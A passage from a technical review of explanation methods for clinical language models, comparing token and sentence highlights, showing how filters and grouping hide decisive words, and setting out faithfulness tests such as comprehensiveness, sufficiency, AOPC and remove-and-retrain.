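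Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses, about explanations for a model that uses admission notes to predict a patient's risk of death. The clinicians compared word highlights from LIME, word highlights from attention weights, similar past patients, and rationales written in prose. Fifteen preferred the prose rationales and twelve preferred LIME, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of 32.

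LIME and attention both highlighted words, but clinicians responded to them very differently. Fourteen said that LIME's words matched their own thinking; one mentioned "intubated" and "unresponsive". Twenty-one criticised the relevance of the words chosen by attention. The size of the unit can't explain this difference, so a team that gets complaints about a token display should check the attribution method before assuming that grouping will solve the problem.

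GPT-4 wrote the prose rationales, and a different model made the predictions, so the clinicians' preference is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness. Hou and Wang also screened the examples for obvious errors, so the clinicians saw the explanations at their best. A later section covers the separate question of whether explanations help a reviewer catch a wrong output.

We know of no trial from 2025 or 2026 that gave clinicians highlights of different sizes and measured their speed or accuracy, though one may exist in research on medical coding or chart review. The earlier clinician studies by Stremmel and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues each used only one size of highlight. A hospital could compare sizes by having each coder review some records with token highlights, some with sentence highlights and some with none. This would remove much of the variation between people that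 weakened the crowd study. Both kinds of highlight should use scores from the same attribution method and cover the same share of the text, so that only the unit of highlighting differs.

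## How grouping hides the words that decide

A highlighted sentence is easier to read than scattered tokens, but the prediction may have depended on only one or two of its words. Miok and colleagues found signs of this in their kidney-stone summaries. In 20 of them, they deleted LIME's ten highest-ranked words one at a time, starting with the strongest. After each deletion, they recorded the model's confidence in its original prediction of a short or long hospital stay. The first one or two deletions usually lowered confidence sharply, and after three or four it barely changed. Deleting random words lowered confidence more gradually.

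The model, a fine-tuned ModernBERT, took up to 1,024 tokens of each summary as input, so a few words could outweigh hundreds of others. If two such words are in a 25-word sentence, a sentence display gives all 25 the same colour, and the reader can't tell that the other 23 hardly mattered.

The test covers only 20 cases and one model. That model was trained on a few hundred summaries and may have relied on fewer cues than a model with more training data. The curve may also flatten because LIME ranked the later words badly. Miok and colleagues do not report which words caused the sharp falls, and those words may not have been medical terms, since LIME's lists for these summaries often included words such as "no" and "and".

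### A hospital name in a convincing sentence

An invented example shows how misleading a sentence highlight can be. A model predicts whether patients in intensive care will die in hospital. It gives one patient a probability of 0.82, and the display highlights this sentence:

> Transferred from St Mary's for management of septic shock.

Deleting "St Mary's" lowers the predicted probability of death to 0.41, while deleting "septic shock" lowers it only to 0.79. St Mary's is a small hospital that transfers only its sickest patients, so many of its patients in the training data died, and the model relies on the name. A doctor would probably still find the sentence-level explanation convincing, because septic shock is often fatal.

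The model may still use the diagnosis despite the small effect of "septic shock", because the record may mention it elsewhere. Either way, the effect of the hospital name is a problem, because an equally ill patient from another hospital might get a probability near 0.41, and the staff might watch that patient less closely.

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) describes the general problem in data from several institutions. A model learns features that identify a note's source and links them to how common the predicted category was there. Its predictions can then fail where the category is more or less common. The clue may be harder to spot than a name. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a hospital that starts every narrative with the same boilerplate.

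The same work suggests asking whether the prediction would change if the patient were in the same condition at a different hospital. Here, an auditor could replace "St Mary's" with another hospital's name, which also keeps the sentence grammatical.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the share of a unit's effect that comes from its one or two strongest tokens. The software should first join subwords into words, so that "St Mary's" counts as two words however the tokenizer splits it. Suppose that deleting the whole transfer sentence lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.38. The concentration is then

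$$C = \frac{f(x) - f(x \setminus k)}{f(x) - f(x \setminus s)} = \frac{0.82 - 0.41}{0.82 - 0.38} \approx 93\%$$

where $k$ is the strongest one or two words and $s$ is the sentence. The result can exceed 100% if the rest of the sentence pushes the other way. If removing the sentence changes nothing, the ratio is undefined.

A developer who already has token scores can estimate concentration without running the model again by dividing the sum of the two largest absolute word scores in a sentence by the sum of all its absolute word scores. Absolute values keep the total from falling to zero when positive and negative scores cancel. The table gives this estimate for the four sentences of the earlier heart failure note, with the subword scores of "furosemide" added together and each token of C treated as a word.

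| Sentence | Words | Strongest two | Concentration | Concentration if all words scored equally |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| A: "Denies chest pain" | 3 | "Denies" and either other word | 75% | 67% |
| B: "Started furosemide 40 mg IV…" | 11 | "furosemide", "overload" | 92% | 18% |
| C: discharge arrangements | 40 | any two | 5% | 5% |
| D: "BNP 1,840 today" | 3 | "1,840", "BNP" | 100% | 67% |

The last column matters because short sentences always have a high concentration. A and D are so short that their figures mean little. B's figure is more informative because 2 of its 11 words account for almost the whole effect.

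Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, use a related measure, entropy, to estimate how hard an explanation is to understand:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of one piece of the explanation. Entropy is low when a few pieces have most of the total score. Calculated over the words in each sentence, it is 0.79 for B and 3.69 for C. Entropy uses every score, but few coders would know how to interpret 0.79. "Two words account for 92% of this sentence's score" is clearer, especially if the display also marks those words.

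A high concentration is not a fault in itself. In B, the two strongest words are "overload" and a drug for fluid overload, both good reasons to suspect heart failure. When concentration is high, a reviewer should look at the particular words and judge whether they are a sound basis for the prediction.

### Numbers and negations in long sentences

A single number can decide a prediction. Suppose that a model predicts acute kidney injury from a note containing this sentence:

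> Comfortable overnight on room air, with haemoglobin 11.2, sodium 138, creatinine 4.1 and platelets 210.

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Changing "4.1" to "0.9", a normal value, lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12, and changing the other numbers has almost no effect. The model is using the right evidence, but the highlight covers four test results and a remark about the patient's night, so a coder has to guess which part mattered. The highlight would look the same if the model had relied on the platelet count instead.

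A negation can be just as important. A model might assign the code for endocarditis to a patient whose notes say "Blood cultures taken on arrival and again on day two showed no growth." An auditor can delete "no" and run the model again. If the probability of the code rises, the model was using the negation, but if it barely changes, the model may be treating any mention of blood cultures as a sign of infection. A sentence score alone does not distinguish these cases, because the mention of cultures can outweigh "no" even in a model that uses both.

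### Effects that exist only between sentences

Sometimes the evidence depends on two sentences together. Suppose that a model predicts a harmful drug reaction. One sentence says that the patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and another, two pages later, reports bleeding around the brain. The model gives a probability of 0.05 with neither sentence, 0.06 with only the first, 0.08 with only the second and 0.80 with both. The part of the rise that needs both sentences is

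$$0.80 - 0.06 - 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.71$$

The total rise is 0.75, so almost all of it comes from the combination of the two sentences. But the sentence-level Shapley values are 0.365 and 0.385, and a display would colour both sentences. It would look the same if each sentence independently raised the probability by that amount. Token scores have the same weakness, so returning to smaller units would not solve it. A heading that the software has separated from its text is a simpler case, because the reader needs both pieces to see the mistake.

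One remedy is to score tokens in pairs. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein compared explanations that highlighted single tokens, pairs of tokens, or pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring words). To build the span pairs, they scored pairs of tokens from two parts of the input, used an algorithm to group strongly linked tokens into spans, and gave each span pair the average score of the token pairs inside it. They tested BERT and BART, another language model, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and on checking a claim against evidence, both with general text.

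*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, illustrates the idea with a claim about the Rodney King riots. Single-token highlights might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A span pair can link "the most populous county in the USA" in one text to "Los Angeles County" in the other, which shows the reader how the two texts relate.

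The study had twelve comparisons, one for each combination of two models, two tasks and three scoring methods. Each kind of explanation could use the same number of tokens.

| Test | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removing the top tokens changes the prediction most often | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Keeping only the top tokens preserves the prediction most often | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

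Span pairs also agreed better with human annotations than single tokens did. In 9 of the 12 comparisons, they were the most useful to a second model that had to predict the first model's answers. But they never did best on the removal test. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the extra words that make a span coherent, many of which do not contribute to the prediction. Like sentences, spans add context that helps the reader but takes up space that more influential words could have filled.

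The results on longer texts are discouraging for clinical records. On the fact-checking task, which had longer inputs, span pairs did little or no better than random tokens at preserving the prediction. Discharge summaries are longer still, and one with 100 sentences has 4,950 possible sentence pairs. Averaging can also dilute a single strong link, as it does with sentence scores, so a display of span pairs should mark the strongest words in each span.

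### The reason the reader supplies

When a display highlights a sentence, a clinician can usually find a medical reason in it for the prediction, but that reason may have played no part in the model's output. For example, a doctor who sees the transfer sentence highlighted thinks of septic shock because she knows how septic shock affects patients.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, found real notes in which this could easily happen. They trained BioClinicalBERT on records from 1,956 planned spine operations to predict which patients would go home the next day. Although they used the notes' dates to exclude text written too close to discharge, SHAP still gave some of the highest scores to "discharge", its abbreviation "dc" and words about timing. The model had picked up the surgical team's own plans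 from the notes.

In one example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", the audit masks "tomorrow". If a display highlighted the whole sentence, a surgeon might conclude that the model had detected good pain control. Token scores would highlight "tomorrow", the word that reveals the discharge plan.

Cho and colleagues masked such words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its probabilities then matched the real discharge rates better, but it found fewer of the patients who went home the next day. They acknowledge that some of the masked words may reflect sound clinical planning. Their audit masks a word only if it has a high score and appears on a prepared list of discharge terms. A similar list of medical shortcuts would probably not include "St Mary's", so someone still has to check the high-scoring words that are not on it.

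Even highlighting the right word does not fully explain a prediction. Mu and Chen (2026) argue in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* that highlights show where the evidence is but not which concept the model took from it. A model might respond to the words "septic shock" because they refer to the illness or because they often appear in one hospital's note template. Mu and Chen list templates, separators and boilerplate among the features that clinical models can exploit.

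Mu and Chen instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal signals into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. A language model describes each feature from the passages where it is most active, then labels it as relevant or as an artefact such as boilerplate. Mu and Chen remove the artefacts during training and score how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction. On 30 records, these scores ranked the features in almost the same order as the effect of removing each one, with a correlation of 0.976.

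That result supports the measured effects, but it does not test whether the labels are accurate. A language model, like a doctor, can give a set of passages a medical label that sounds plausible but doesn't fit them, so an auditor should be able to see the passages behind each label.

### Filters that remove evidence

Developers often trim a list of influential words before showing it to anyone. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, used integrated gradients to explain a model that predicts deaths among heart failure patients in intensive care. "To enhance readability", they dropped numbers, separators and tokens of one or two characters. They also set aside common words such as "in", "to" and "with". Since "in" and "to" have only two letters, the short-token rule apparently did not apply everywhere.

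In *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a similar filter for a model that predicts whether a kidney tumour is cancerous. They took the absolute value of each score, averaged the subword scores into word scores, dropped words of one or two characters, and kept the 15 highest-scoring words in each report.

The next table applies the two length and number rules to invented phrases. It counts each word as one token but splits decimals at the decimal point, as a BERT tokenizer does.

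| Text in the record | After the heart failure filter | After the kidney tumour filter |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | fever | fever |
| Potassium 6.8 | Potassium | Potassium |
| Sodium 118 | Sodium | Sodium 118 |
| MI ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Likely dc today | Likely today | Likely today |
| 2.3 cm mass | mass | mass |

A potassium of 6.8 can stop the heart, but the filtered list shows only "Potassium", as it would for a normal result. Filtering also turns "no fever" into "fever" and removes "MI" (heart attack) from the phrase that rules one out. Both filters would also have hidden "dc", one of the clearest shortcuts in the study by Cho and colleagues.

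Subwords make short-token rules even riskier. Gao and colleagues report that their tokenizer splits "extubated" into "ex", "tub" and "ated". Their rule would drop "ex". If the tokenizer splits "intubated" the same way, the list would show "tub" and "ated" both for a patient just put on a ventilator and for one just taken off it. Some of the scores for "in", which the team set aside as a common word, might also come from "intubated". Joining subwords before filtering, as Fan and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

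In the kidney study, the filter may have hidden the influence of tumour measurements in the text. Besides the report text, the model received a table of tumour characteristics taken from the reports, and size was the most influential of these. In the text, sizes appear as "2.3 cm" or "2.7 x 2.7 cm", and the filter removes every piece of both. The words with the highest scores included "huge", which the filter keeps because it has four letters. The filtered list therefore cannot show whether the text part of the model used the measurements.

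Fan and colleagues also interpret higher scores as stronger evidence of cancer, although absolute values do not show direction.

Once a list contains only medical-looking words, readers tend to give each one a medical explanation. In the heart failure study, a clinical expert assessed the remaining tokens. The paper links "status", "reflex" and "shock" to mental well-being, and attributes their importance to the poor outcomes of patients with delirium. But in intensive care, "shock" usually means circulatory failure, and "status" is often part of "status post", which introduces a past operation. The list does not show which sense the model responded to, or whether it distinguished between them.

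To keep a list short without hiding evidence, the software can hide low-scoring words of every kind and keep any high-scoring word, even if it is "no", a number or an underscore. If it hides a group of tokens, it should show their combined score so that a reviewer notices when much of the prediction depends on them.

### When single words mislead

Defenders of grouping can reply that single words mislead too. "No" at the top of a list is useless to a coder who can't see what it negates. "4.1" could be a creatinine, a potassium or the size of a tumour in centimetres. Miok and colleagues conclude from their results that explanations should use phrases or medical entities, and suggest finding these before removing function words. Sun and colleagues found that single-token explanations often agreed with human annotations less well than random tokens did.

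High scores for function words may also come from LIME, which tests the model on text with words removed. A high score for "and" might therefore reflect how the model behaves on text that no clinician would write. An auditor should confirm the effect, for example by rewording the sentence without "and", before reporting that the model relies on a shortcut.

The reply is right about a coder deciding whether the record supports a code, because she needs the whole statement more than she needs to know which word influenced the prediction. It is also right when many words in a sentence each contribute a little, because no single word would explain the prediction better than the sentence does.

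An auditor who wants to know what the model relies on needs the token scores, because a hospital name or a stray "dc" is easier to spot in a list of them than in a sentence that makes medical sense. The coder needs context, but that doesn't justify hiding the token scores when a few words in a sentence account for most of its total. The display can colour the whole sentence and underline its strongest words, so that she sees both "creatinine" and "4.1", or notices that the underlined words are "St Mary's".

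Some patterns only appear across many sentences. When "no" is the strongest word in "no growth on blood cultures", a reader can see from the sentence why it might matter. But if it is the strongest word in twenty unrelated sentences, the model may be responding to a template or a doctor's writing style, and an auditor will need the token scores from all twenty to notice the pattern.

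## Testing a grouped explanation against the model

A developer can test a sentence-level display by removing a highlighted sentence from the record and running the model again. If the display is faithful, this should change the prediction more than removing other text of the same length. A display can pass this test and still mislead its reader, because the effect may come from only a few words in the sentence.

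Suppose that a model gives code 421.0 a probability of 0.80, and the display highlights one sentence of the discharge summary:

> Treated for MSSA bacteraemia with fever and a new heart murmur, now stable on IV antibiotics and referred to the infusion clinic today.

The sentence has 25 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. A coder would find it convincing, because a bloodstream infection with a new murmur is good evidence for endocarditis. The developer removes different pieces of text, restoring the full record each time:

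| Text removed | Tokens | Probability | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | |
| The highlighted sentence | 25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A random sentence of equal length | 25 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Only "infusion clinic" | 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

### Removing the sentence or keeping only the sentence

**Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the output when the software removes the top-ranked text $s$ from the record $x$:

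$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus s) = 0.80 - 0.30 = 0.50$$

A high value means the text had a large effect. Leave-one-out scores use the same formula, so a display that already uses them cannot fail this test on its top sentence. The test is informative for summed token scores, Shapley values and attention weights.

**Sufficiency** is the fall in the output when the software keeps only the top-ranked text:

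$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(s)$$

A lower sufficiency value is better. If the model gives 0.70 for the highlighted sentence alone, sufficiency is 0.10. Low comprehensiveness with good sufficiency is a reason to check the record for other copies of the sentence, because removing only one copy may not change the model's output.

Edin and colleagues used an averaged version of both measures for medical coding. Their comprehensiveness is

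$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\max\bigl(0,\; f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\bigr)}{f(x)}$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the record with its $i$ highest-ranked tokens masked. For sufficiency, they mask the lowest-ranked tokens instead, leaving at most $K$. They set $K$ to 100, because averaging over the whole record pushed comprehensiveness towards 1 and sufficiency towards 0, which made it hard to see differences.

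Dividing by $f(x)$ makes codes with different starting probabilities easier to compare. The $\max$ counts any rise in the output as zero, so it can overstate the average fall. If masking irrelevant tokens raises the output by 0.02 half the time and lowers it by 0.02 the other half, the average fall should be 0, but this formula gives 0.01 before the division. A small positive value is therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

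### The area over the perturbation curve

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) tests the ranking of several units. The software removes the top unit, then the top two, and so on, and averages the falls:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\bigr]$$

Suppose that the model's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30 without the top sentence, 0.24 without the top two and 0.20 without the top three. The falls are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.60, so the AOPC, which is their average, is 0.55. If another method ranks the same three sentences in reverse order, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.70 and 0.20, and the AOPC is 0.25. Comprehensiveness for the three sentences together is 0.60 in both cases, so only the AOPC differs between the better and worse rankings.

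This formula assumes that every unit supports the prediction. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, adapted it for explanations with negative scores. Removing a unit with a negative score should raise the output, so they remove the $K_p$ positive and $K_n$ negative units in two separate passes:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K_p + K_n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K_p}\bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\bigr] + \sum_{j=1}^{K_n}\bigl[f(x^{(j)}) - f(x)\bigr]\right)$$

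Either version tests only the order of the units. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the AOPC unchanged, so AOPC cannot show whether darker colours in a display stand for larger effects. To test the colours, a developer has to compare each sentence's score with the measured effect of removing it.

Edin and colleagues also warn against using AOPC to compare different models. A single deletion can remove the prediction of a model that depends on one phrase, but not that of a model that draws on the whole record, however good the explanation is. For a similar reason, a fair comparison between token and sentence displays requires removing the same number of tokens for each.

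### A random baseline of the same length

Removing any 25 tokens can disturb a prediction. In the endocarditis case, removing the highlighted sentence lowered the probability by 0.50, which is 0.35 more than removing a random sentence did. One random sentence could be unusual, so the developer should remove perhaps 100 random stretches of 25 tokens, one at a time, and count how many lower the probability by 0.50 or more. Whole stretches are a better match for a sentence than 25 scattered tokens, which would leave gaps throughout the record.

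A study of deaths in intensive care shows how much the baseline can affect the interpretation of a result. In *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) trained models on clinical notes and on time series such as blood pressure. They ranked tokens with attention-based methods and time points with integrated gradients, then masked the top 5, 10 or 15. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Before masking, it was 0.80 for the text model and 0.83 for the model that combined notes and time series.

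| Number masked | Text, top-ranked | Text, random | Time series, top-ranked | Time series, random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.664 | 0.726 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.595 | 0.674 |
| 15 | 0.734 | 0.799 | 0.585 | 0.632 |

Masking the top-ranked time points lowered the area far more than masking the top-ranked tokens, but masking random time points produced much of the same fall. With 15 masked, the top-ranked tokens lowered the area by 0.065 more than random tokens did, and the top-ranked time points by only 0.047 more than random ones. Ravichandran and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model relies heavily on the time series, but the larger fall does not mean that the time-series explanations are more faithful.

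### Deleting tokens inside the sentence

The highlighted sentence passes both the comprehensiveness test and the random baseline. Deleting only "infusion clinic", however, lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.36, so the concentration is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.36}{0.80 - 0.30} = \frac{0.44}{0.50} = 88\%$$

After those two tokens are removed, removing the other 23 lowers the probability by only another 0.06. The coloured sentence does not show that most of the effect came from the referral.

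The developer should also run the reverse test by deleting the other 23 tokens and keeping "infusion clinic". If the probability stays near 0.80, the medical words hardly matter. If it falls to 0.45, the prediction depends on the referral and the medical words together, and the coder's reading is partly right.

If the developer already has token scores, these checks add two runs for each highlighted sentence. But the scores may be wrong and miss the two tokens that matter most. Deleting each token in turn doesn't depend on the scores, but takes 25 runs for a 25-token sentence. Testing every pair takes 300, which is practical for an audit of a few records but not for every prediction. The two-token deletion also needs its own baseline, made by deleting random pairs of tokens.

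### Repeating the test

LIME and sampled versions of SHAP can give different scores on each run, so a developer should repeat them on the same record with the same model and check whether the top sentence and its comprehensiveness stay the same.

Retraining the model from different random seeds tests whether the explanation method works reliably for this kind of model. The top sentence may change because two trained models use different evidence, so a change does not mean that either explanation is wrong. Large differences in comprehensiveness between the trained models are more worrying.

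Edin and colleagues found such swings for attention. Across their ten trained copies of one model, comprehensiveness was lower when more of the top five tokens were punctuation or similar marks. Even ten copies may be too few. When they later retrained the models and used 242 test records instead of 61, one training strategy produced much better attention explanations than before. They attributed this to chance, because none of its ten new runs was an outlier.

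### The broken-text objection

All of these tests run the model on text with pieces missing. The model was trained on complete records, so its output may change because the altered text is unlike its training data, as well as because evidence was removed. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution, or off-manifold. LIME, SHAP and removal scores have the same problem.

Miok and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chest pain. They used LIME to make 500 variants with random words masked, and ran their model for predicting long hospital stays on each. The model put the probability of a long stay above 0.75 for 86 of them (17.2%). One variant scored 0.778 although it had lost the words "chest" and "dyspnea" and most of its grammar. Some high-scoring variants had only ten tokens left.

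The example is weaker than it first appears. Miok and colleagues do not report the model's output for the intact note, so it is unclear how much the masking changed the prediction. A variant that still contains "diabetes" and "nitroglycerin" retains some evidence of a serious illness. The model was also trained on discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones, so a short note about chest pain differed from its training data even before masking. Still, the result shows that a confident output does not mean the model can handle the text.

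Removing text can distort a faithfulness test in either direction. An irrelevant sentence will seem important if the gap itself lowers the model's output, and an important sentence will seem irrelevant if the model makes confident predictions from fragments. Sufficiency is the more vulnerable measure because a record reduced to one sentence is unlike anything in the training data. By contrast, removing 25 tokens from a MIMIC-III summary of median length changes less than 2% of the text.

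### Remedies and their costs

The random baseline is the easiest remedy. If removing any sentence of this length lowers the probability by about 0.15, the developer can attribute roughly that much of the drop to the disturbance. The correction is imperfect because a gap in the middle of an argument may be more disruptive than a gap in a list.

Another easy remedy is to remove less text. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) tested explanations of a dementia detector by masking between 5% and 50% of the tokens. It treats the 50% condition as a stress test because the result may partly reflect the model's sensitivity to unfamiliar text.

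A developer can also replace words, as with the hospital's name in the earlier example. If "infusion clinic" becomes "cardiology clinic", a fall in the probability is better evidence of the effect of "infusion". But the replacement has its own meaning, and "cardiology" might raise the probability of a heart infection. The developer should therefore try several replacements chosen by someone with medical knowledge. A language model can suggest replacements automatically, but Sampling and Occlusion, which relies on such suggestions, was far too slow for routine review.

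The most thorough remedy is to retrain the model on the altered text, so that masked records are no longer unfamiliar. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, developed a version called Recursive ROAR (ROAR stands for "remove and retrain"):

1. Train a model and score the tokens in every record.
2. Mask the top-ranked 10% of tokens in every record.
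3. Train a new model on the masked records and measure its performance.
4. Score the tokens again with the new model, mask another 10%, and repeat.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens, and compare the two performance curves.

If the scores are faithful, performance should fall faster than with random masking. The rescoring in step 4 deals with repeated evidence. Without it, a model could lose one mention of a diagnosis and learn from another, and a faithful method would appear to fail. Madsen and colleagues saw this in records labelled for diabetes, which averaged more than 2,000 tokens and where plain gradients passed the test only with rescoring.

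In a test of four ways of scoring tokens on eight datasets, two of them clinical, none was consistently the most faithful. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and was rarely worth it. The results depended on both the task and the model, so a hospital can't rely on a test of another system.

The test requires a lot of computation. Nine levels of masking with five seeds each require 45 trained models for one explanation method and another 45 for the random baseline. The method must also score every record in the dataset at each round, which Madsen and colleagues consider infeasible for SHAP. The test evaluates an explanation method over a whole dataset, using models that the hospital will never run, so it can help a developer choose a method but cannot show that a particular highlighted sentence affected a patient's prediction.

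A compromise that takes less computation is to fine-tune the deployed model on records with missing text. Edin and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on records with about 90% of the tokens masked. This took about 2.5 hours, compared with 8 hours for the original training, and F1 rose from 67.7 to 68.1. They wanted the model to ignore irrelevant words, but the fine-tuning should also make masked records less unlike the data the model was trained on. The hospital would then have to use the fine-tuned model for its predictions, because tests on it do not apply to the original.

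### What clinical studies have found

In 2024, Edin and colleagues wrote that earlier studies of explainable medical coding had judged only the plausibility of explanations, not their faithfulness. They compared explanation methods on 61 discharge summaries with about 14 codes each. AttInGrad, which combines attention with gradients, was more faithful than attention alone on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It had better comprehensiveness than gradient-based methods but slightly worse sufficiency, so which method looked best depended on the measure.

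Three studies from 2026 tested explanations of other medical models. Zhou and colleagues compared SHAP, integrated gradients and GPT-4o as explainers of a BERT-type model that judges whether published medical studies are methodologically rigorous. They chose 200 study records, spread evenly over the model's predicted probabilities so that many were difficult cases. The records contained 80,901 tokens in total. GPT-4o could mask tokens and see how the model's output changed. It first masked each token separately, then masked 100 to 300 combinations of its choice, and finally scored every token.

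Integrated gradients had an AOPC of 0.225 and SHAP 0.222, with overlapping confidence intervals. GPT-4o scored 0.025 to 0.029, depending on whether its instructions included the text of the tokens or just their positions, and cost about a dollar per record. SHAP used 86 model runs for a 512-token text, so many neighbouring tokens must have shared a score. Zhou and colleagues see GPT-4o's failure as a limitation of current language models, but they tested only one, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and gave it no worked examples.

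SHAP and integrated gradients had almost the same AOPC, but the correlation between their token scores was only 0.367. Two explanations of a prediction can therefore score equally well on AOPC and still assign different scores to the same tokens.

The AOPC values also need careful interpretation, because the model may tend to answer "not rigorous" when text is missing. It gave the integrated gradients baseline, a text of padding tokens, an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, while 41.5% of the studies in the sample were rigorous. Zhou and colleagues warn that this low starting point may inflate the scores of tokens that support a "rigorous" label. If the model has this tendency, masking almost anything in the AOPC test will lower the output, which makes positive tokens look important and negative tokens look unimportant. Masking tokens in random order would have measured the tendency, but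 the study compared only the explainers.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde tested integrated gradients on three BERT models that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. The first model fills in a blank after the words "Patient has diagnosis", the second is an ordinary classifier, and the third is a classifier that also receives the fill-in text. In the deletion test, they masked the tokens that most supported a prediction of dementia and measured how much the predicted probability of dementia fell. In the insertion test, they restored masked tokens and measured how much it rose. Positive values support the explanation. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds on 48 test transcripts.

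| Model | Test | 5% of tokens | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fill-in | Deletion | 0.008 ± 0.016 | 0.006 ± 0.013 | −0.032 ± 0.014 |
| Fill-in | Insertion | −0.019 ± 0.019 | −0.035 ± 0.040 | −0.092 ± 0.061 |
| Classifier | Deletion | 0.026 ± 0.029 | 0.014 ± 0.033 | 0.007 ± 0.028 |
| Classifier | Insertion | 0.037 ± 0.023 | 0.081 ± 0.039 | 0.122 ± 0.056 |
| Classifier with fill-in text | Deletion | 0.030 ± 0.028 | 0.043 ± 0.041 | 0.026 ± 0.044 |
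| Classifier with fill-in text | Insertion | 0.028 ± 0.019 | 0.079 ± 0.029 | 0.123 ± 0.042 |

The fill-in model was the most accurate, at 83% compared with 81% for the other two, but its explanations did worst. Restoring the words that supposedly supported a dementia prediction made the model less likely to predict dementia. For the classifiers, insertion gave clearer support than deletion, where no effect was much larger than its standard deviation. The insertion results are hard to interpret, though. By the paper's definition, restoring the masked tokens would recreate the original transcript, so both tests would give the same value. Since the values differ, the insertion test probably started from a more heavily masked transcript.

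When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ranked tokens by absolute score and masked the top half, the ordinary classifier's probability of dementia rose by 0.33. They attribute the rise to masking many strong tokens that counted against dementia. Another possible explanation, based on the broken-text objection, is that a transcript full of gaps may resemble disordered speech. A random baseline could help separate the two explanations.

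They also ran SHAP on one of the fill-in models. Only 11 of the 20 words with the strongest average scores under integrated gradients had the same direction under SHAP, about as many as expected by chance. "Cookies", for example, counted towards dementia under one method and against it under the other.

Mu and Chen tested the accuracy of score sizes most directly. They used gradients to estimate the effect of each concept inside a model that predicts death after discharge, which took about six minutes for a whole test set. To check the estimates, they removed about 180 concepts one at a time in each of 30 documents and measured the exact change in log-odds. The estimates ranked the concepts well, but their typical error was 38% of the average effect, so they do not show precisely how much each concept contributed.

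Removing a concept leaves the text intact but can still put the model in an unfamiliar internal state. The check also excluded documents with predicted probabilities below 0.05 or above 0.95, and used a model trained with one seed. None of the three studies from 2026 ran the same comparison on sentence scores, though a developer could do so with 101 model runs for a 100-sentence record.

### What a pass establishes

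If deleting or replacing the highlighted sentence changes the model's output more than doing the same to random text of the same length, the developer has evidence that the sentence affected the output for this record. The evidence is stronger if both deletion and replacement show this. If deleting words within the sentence also shows that the effect is spread over many of them, colouring the whole sentence represents the effect fairly.

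A sentence can pass the test even if it is poor medical evidence or the code is wrong. A sentence containing the infusion-clinic shortcut passes because the model uses that shortcut. In Ravichandran and colleagues' study, the top-ranked tokens clearly affected the predictions but overlapped very little with the text that a final-year medical student marked as relevant in 200 cases (F1 between 0.075 and 0.166). For instance, the student marked "no melena" (no blood in the stool) where the explanation included only "melena".

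A pass on one record also does not show that the next patient's record will pass. Before relying on a display, a hospital should test a sample of its own records, including some where the model was wrong, and report how many pass. A sample of only correct predictions may make the display look better than it is. Edin and colleagues found that explanations matched the annotated evidence much less well for codes that the model had missed. Zhou and colleagues, however, found little change in AOPC when they kept only the 141 records that their model had classified correctly.

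## Linking generated clinical text to source sentences

The methods so far explain a single prediction, such as the probability of a code. A model that writes a summary or answers a question makes a new prediction for every token, based on the record and the text it has already written. Each generated token therefore has its own attribution score for every token in the record. The scores form a matrix, with a row for each generated token and a column for each source token, and the software has to group both the rows and the columns into sentences.

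*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) pairs excerpts from hospital notes, averaging 381 words, with clinicians' answers, averaging 73 words. For an average pair, grouping word-to-word scores by sentence reduces the number of scores from nearly 28,000 to about 130.

### Averaging the scores for each pair of sentences

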